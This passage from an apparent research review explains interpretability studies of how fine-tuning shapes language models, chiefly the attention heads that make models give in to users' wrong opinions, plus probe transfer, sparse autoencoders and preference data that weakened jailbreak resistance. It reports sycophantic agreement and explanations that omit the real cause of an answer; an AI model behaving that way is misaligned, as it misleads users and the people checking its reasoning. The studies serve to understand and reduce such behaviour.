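Sycophancy looks more local. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used science questions that three tuned models answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)." They patched one attention head at a time, replacing its output in the run with the opinion by its output in the run without it. The effect of a head is the share of the opinion's influence that this undoes:

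$$\text{effect} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

Δ is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the suggested one. Suppose Δ is 4 without the opinion and −2 with it. If patching a head raises Δ to −1.3, the head's effect is 0.7/6, or about 0.12.

A head could have a large effect just because it delivers whatever answer the model is about to give. To identify such heads, the researchers also swapped the letters of two options without adding an opinion, so the model's answer changed for a legitimate reason. Heads that mattered in both tests retrieve answers, while those that mattered only when there was an opinion carry the opinion. In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion began to influence the end of the prompt at about layer 12, and the model retrieved its answer from layer 17 onwards. Patching only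 the four strongest opinion heads cut sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5% of the selected questions.

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the Llama base model. Nine of the ten strongest answer-retrieval heads were the same in both models, with average effects of 0.118 and 0.117. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were also the same, but tuning had changed them much more. The ten strongest in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116 there and 0.051 in the base model.

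The opinion heads probably got stronger, but "more than twice as strong" may overstate the increase. The researchers chose those ten heads because they were strong in the tuned model, which biases the comparison towards finding them weaker elsewhere. A line fitted to all the early heads gives an increase of only about a third. The effect is measured as a share of the opinion's influence, so a higher figure means that more of that influence passes through these heads, not that the tuned model agrees with users more often. The comparison covers everything Meta did after pretraining, so it doesn't show whether supervised or preference tuning was responsible.

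### Which training stage strengthens sycophancy?

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, followed the same kind of mechanism through successive stages of training. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. They tested four cues that pointed to a wrong answer: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an example in which the same question had the wrong label. In three of the five models, patching eight attention heads reversed between 69% and 92% of the answers that the cues had changed. Patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

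Tuning doesn't seem to have produced these heads. When the researchers copied the base model's query and output weights for six of them into the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, the model gave in to the cues 81–82% of the time, compared with 80% before. (Query weights help decide which tokens a head attends to, and output weights help decide what it writes.) Copying the SFT model's early layers into the base model made it give in more, so the method can detect a difference.

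Tuned models can still look much more sycophantic than base models, largely because of how researchers test them. When the prompt was formatted as a chat, the Llama 3.1 8B base model never gave in on questions that both versions could answer, while Meta's tuned version gave in 48% of the time. But the base model rarely answers correctly in chat format, which leaves very few questions on which it could give in. In plain text, the base model gave in 75% of the time and the tuned version 58%. Tuning significantly reduced how often the model gave in for four of the six model pairs tested in plain text.

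A small amount of supervised tuning is enough to make a base model follow cues in chat format. After Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, it followed cues 86–94% of the time on a fixed set of questions. The SFT version of Tülu 3, trained on 939,000 examples, followed them 80% of the time. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the small run also made the model worse at answering the questions when they contained no cue. But the result shows that a chat model can become sycophantic without being rewarded for agreeing.

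In Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the final training stage, which follows DPO, rewards verifiably correct answers rather than preferred ones. The influence of cues grew between the DPO checkpoint and the final one in 12 of 13 comparisons. For the smaller model from each family, the researchers ran each of these checkpoints with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, which moved the influence of a suggested answer 61–73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. This is the best evidence that a training stage changed a specific mechanism, but it does not show what preference fine-tuning changes.

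Their only comparison of an SFT model with its DPO successor used Zephyr, a version of Mistral 7B. A cue raised the probability of the wrong answer by 4.9 percentage points more after DPO than before it, but this difference was not statistically significant. With 100 questions, the true change could plausibly be anything from about −1 to +11 points. Supervised tuning had already increased the cue's effect by 5.4 points, so DPO might have added nothing to that increase or might have more than doubled it.

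How localised the mechanism is depends on the behaviour. DPO reduces toxicity through small changes spread across the network, though a single direction describes their effect fairly well. In sycophancy on multiple-choice questions, a few attention heads account for much of the behaviour, and most of them already play this role before tuning. What preference tuning does to these heads is still unclear, because the clearest changes found so far come from the training stages before and after it.

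### Do tools fitted to the base model still work?

A probe or map of a model made before tuning is useful afterwards only if the tuned model still represents things the same way. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested this for knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence. They compared base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with the finished chat models and with versions that had only had supervised tuning.

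To locate knowledge in a model, the researchers gave it a false statement, such as that Seattle is in France, and patched in activations from a true one, such as that Paris is in France. If patching one layer at one word moves the model's verdict from "false" towards "true", that location helps to store the fact. In Llama, the maps of these locations correlated at 0.98 or higher between the base and chat models on all seven sets of statements, and almost exactly as strongly between the base and SFT models. The maps are coarse because the researchers rounded the scores and set everything in the lower half of the range to zero, so small differences could have disappeared.

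Activations patched from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. The tuned model could still use the base model's representations of facts, and it had also developed new ones that the base model couldn't use.

The results for the other three properties differ:

- **Truthfulness.** The direction that separates true statements from false ones was very similar in the base and tuned models, and the base model's direction could be used to change the tuned model's verdicts.
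- **Refusal.** The direction for refusing a harmful request was different. One taken from the tuned model worked in the base model, but the base model's direction was of limited use in the tuned one.
- **Confidence.** Some neurons mainly adjust how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. These "entropy neurons" were largely the same before and after tuning, so they don't explain why tuned models are more overconfident.

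A base model has already learned to distinguish true statements from false ones, because that helps it predict text. But pretraining does little to teach it to refuse requests the way an assistant does. A tool fitted to the base model is therefore most likely to fail on the behaviours that post-training adds.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, report a similar result for instruction following. They averaged the outputs of a few attention heads while a model followed an instruction, then added the resulting vector to a run without the instruction. Vectors from tuned models could also steer base models. Their comparison of OLMo 2 checkpoints suggests that both supervised tuning and preference tuning contribute to these vectors.

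The comparison by Du and colleagues can't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning. Their SFT version of Llama follows the Tülu 3 recipe and the chat model follows Meta's, so neither was trained from the other. The comparison does show that knowledge and truthfulness remain stable after both supervised tuning alone and full post-training.

### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), unlike a probe, doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. Models seem to represent many more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of only a few of them. Researchers then work out what a feature means from the texts that activate it most.

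Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so it would help if one trained on a base model also worked on the chat model. Du and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Kissane and colleagues that an SAE trained on a base model can reconstruct the activations of its tuned counterpart. This is encouraging, because an SAE that lacked many of the chat model's concepts should reconstruct that model's activations badly. But an SAE could reconstruct activations well even if some of its features had changed meaning, so researchers would still need to check the feature labels on the chat model.

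Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) study preference tuning more directly in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They trained copies of three small instruction-tuned models with six methods, all using versions of the same preference data. Three of the methods, PPO, DPO and GRPO, were introduced earlier. Of the others, SimPO resembles DPO without the reference model, ORPO adds a preference term to supervised tuning, and KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad. The paper calls the starting models "base", but they had already been through post-training, so the results show what an extra round of preference tuning does.

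The researchers trained a new probe on each model to test whether the methods kept preferred and rejected answers apart internally. The probe used the difference between the activations at the end of the two answers to predict which one people had preferred.

| Method | Effect on how well a probe separates preferred from rejected answers |
|---|---|
| KTO, GRPO | Better |
| PPO, SimPO | About the same |
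| DPO, ORPO | Worse in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B |

The drop for DPO is evidence that preference tuning can make a property harder to read. The researchers fitted a new probe each time, so an outdated probe can't explain it. Behaviour also changed little. On a benchmark of chat quality scored out of ten, DPO raised Llama's score from 6.33 to 6.45 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 7.39.

To find out what had happened to the features, Sinha and colleagues used crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models at once. Each feature gets a vector *W*_b in the starting model and *W*_a in the tuned one. The researchers compared the lengths of these vectors,

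$$\rho = \frac{\|W_a\|}{\|W_a\| + \|W_b\|}$$

and the angle between them. A *ρ* near 0.5 means that both models use the feature about equally, while a *ρ* near 1 means that it belongs almost entirely to the tuned model. If the angle is small, the feature has stayed where it was. DPO tended to rotate features that the two models shared, whereas ORPO weakened them.

If fine-tuning rotates a feature, a probe pointing in the feature's old direction picks up less of its signal. The probe still picks up about 87% after a rotation of 30 degrees (the cosine of 30°), half after 60 degrees, and nothing after 90 degrees. The feature is as readable as before, but reading it fully requires a probe that points in its new direction.

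The researchers also applied an SAE from the starting model to the tuned ones and followed one feature in each model family. ORPO sharply reduced that feature's activity in Llama and Qwen. I would not put much weight on this result, because ORPO also cut Llama's chat score from 6.33 to 2.12, so the feature may have weakened only because the tuning damaged the model overall.

The SAE was also trained on only 200,000 tokens, and the paper names a feature number 15,132 although it gives the SAE only 4,096 features. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders can make a shared feature look as if it belongs to only one model, because they are under pressure to use few features.

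Tools fitted to a base model seem to keep working for facts and truth after fine-tuning, but less well for refusal. An extra round of DPO may also rotate some features away from the directions an earlier probe uses. The most direct test would be to fit a truth probe to an SFT model and track the probe's accuracy through preference tuning, which none of these studies did.

### Is computation spread over more parts?

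Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, treat a model as a network of attention and MLP blocks, in which each block's output feeds every later block. They estimate how much each connection matters:

$$I(O, H) = -\langle \nabla_H \mathcal{L},\, O \rangle$$

*O* is the output of one block, *H* is the input of a later block that receives it, and ∇_*H* 𝓛 is how fast the loss 𝓛 changes as *H* changes. The result approximates how much the loss would change if the connection between the two blocks were removed. The loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own answer. The researchers used only maths questions that a model answered correctly both before and after the extra training, with answers of similar length.

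The table gives their results on competition problems, based on roughly the first tenth of each answer. Higher entropy means more varied patterns of activity. High kurtosis means that a few connections matter far more than the rest.

| Model and training after SFT | Average importance (× 10⁻⁴) | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 11.0 → 13.1 | 0.172 → 0.247 | 357 → 223 |
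| Mistral 7B, PPO | 6.8 → 7.7 | 0.141 → 0.209 | 451 → 307 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | 7.0 → 6.9 | 0.160 → 0.134 | 544 → 483 |

GRPO and PPO, which train a model on answers it writes during training, strengthened the connections inside the model and distributed the work more evenly. DPO barely changed average importance, and its results on the two measures of spread conflicted.

The contrast is suggestive, but it includes only one DPO model, which comes from a different family from the others. The reinforcement learning runs trained models to solve maths problems, not to please raters, so they don't show what RLHF does. The effect of reinforcement learning is also less consistent than it appears in the table. On a set of college maths questions, the average importance of DeepSeekMath's connections fell slightly at three of the four answer lengths tested.

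If anything, the sycophancy results suggest that preference tuning concentrates computation. A larger share of the opinion's influence passed through the strongest opinion heads in the tuned Llama than in the base model, which should make that influence easier to trace. DPO changed a great many neurons in GPT-2, but changing many neurons does not necessarily spread the computation over more of them. There is therefore no good evidence that preference tuning spreads computation over more parts of a model.

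### Predicting what DPO will teach

Changes that are hard to find after training may be easier to find in the data beforehand. DPO learns from whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. To list those differences, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, run both sets of answers through an SAE and test which features are significantly more active in one set than in the other. Each such feature suggests something the model may learn.

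They applied this to Dolci, the preference data that Ettinger and colleagues released with Olmo 3, and found signs that training would weaken the model's safeguards. Training on the data did make the model easier to jailbreak, or trick into breaking its rules, than the SFT model it started from. This comparison isolates the preference stage, which few of the other studies do. They also found that the data encouraged sycophancy and excessive styling.

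Their theory extends the exact solution to the RLHF objective. If a reward combines several independent concepts, the tuned model is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\prod_i c_i(y)^{1/\beta}$$

where *c_i*(*y*) is a classifier's score for how well answer *y* expresses concept *i*. As with agreement, a small *β* can turn a slight preference for confident answers into a strong one. Subtracting the logarithm of the classifier's score for confidence from the reward would cancel this preference and leave the others alone.

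To test such corrections, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence and formality in 5% of the data for Llama 3.1 8B. They tried four remedies:

- deleting the tokens that showed the trait
- adding a prompt during training that asked for the trait, so that the model had less reason to adopt it as a general habit
- steering the model's activations towards the trait during training, for the same reason
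- subtracting a score for the trait from the reward

All four could substantially reduce the planted traits, though deleting tokens was less reliable for traits that run through a whole answer.

In that test, the researchers already knew which trait to remove. With real data, they would have to choose from a list of differences, and a feature can be more common in preferred answers without DPO teaching it. Still, developers could in principle use the same method before training to check whether a dataset favours legible answers that show their working or plausible ones that merely sound sure.

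### Readable internals and readable explanations

Preference tuning rewards text, so two models that assign the same probabilities as each other to every answer have the same DPO loss, even if they compute those probabilities differently. The objective therefore does not favour internals that people can understand, or require a model's written explanations to reflect those internals.

A model can therefore be easy to analyse and still give a poor explanation. A researcher can trace how a user's opinion affects Llama's answer through a few attention heads, but the user sees only the answer, perhaps with an argument that never mentions the opinion. A model that is hard to analyse can also give a good explanation, since anyone can check that 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 408 without knowing which neurons did the multiplication.

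Understanding a mechanism also doesn't show whether an answer is right. When Gupta and colleagues cut Gemma 2 2B's attention to a user's suggestion by 90%, they removed 75% of the extra mistakes that wrong suggestions caused, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct suggestions added. The attention heads carry the suggestion whether or not it is true. A truth probe doesn't reliably solve this, because a model can represent a wrong answer as true. The probe that Wen and colleagues tried did little better than chance on their tuned model's errors.

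The mechanism can also change when a model writes out its reasoning. The sycophancy studies mostly took the model's answer from its next letter or word, with no chain of thought. When Tülu 3 8B reasoned first, it followed cues on 10% of arithmetic problems instead of 84%, presumably because it could work out the answer. On knowledge questions, where there is less to work out, the rate fell only from 92% to 64%. To connect the two kinds of evidence, researchers could patch the opinion heads while a model writes its reasoning and see whether the argument changes along with the answer.
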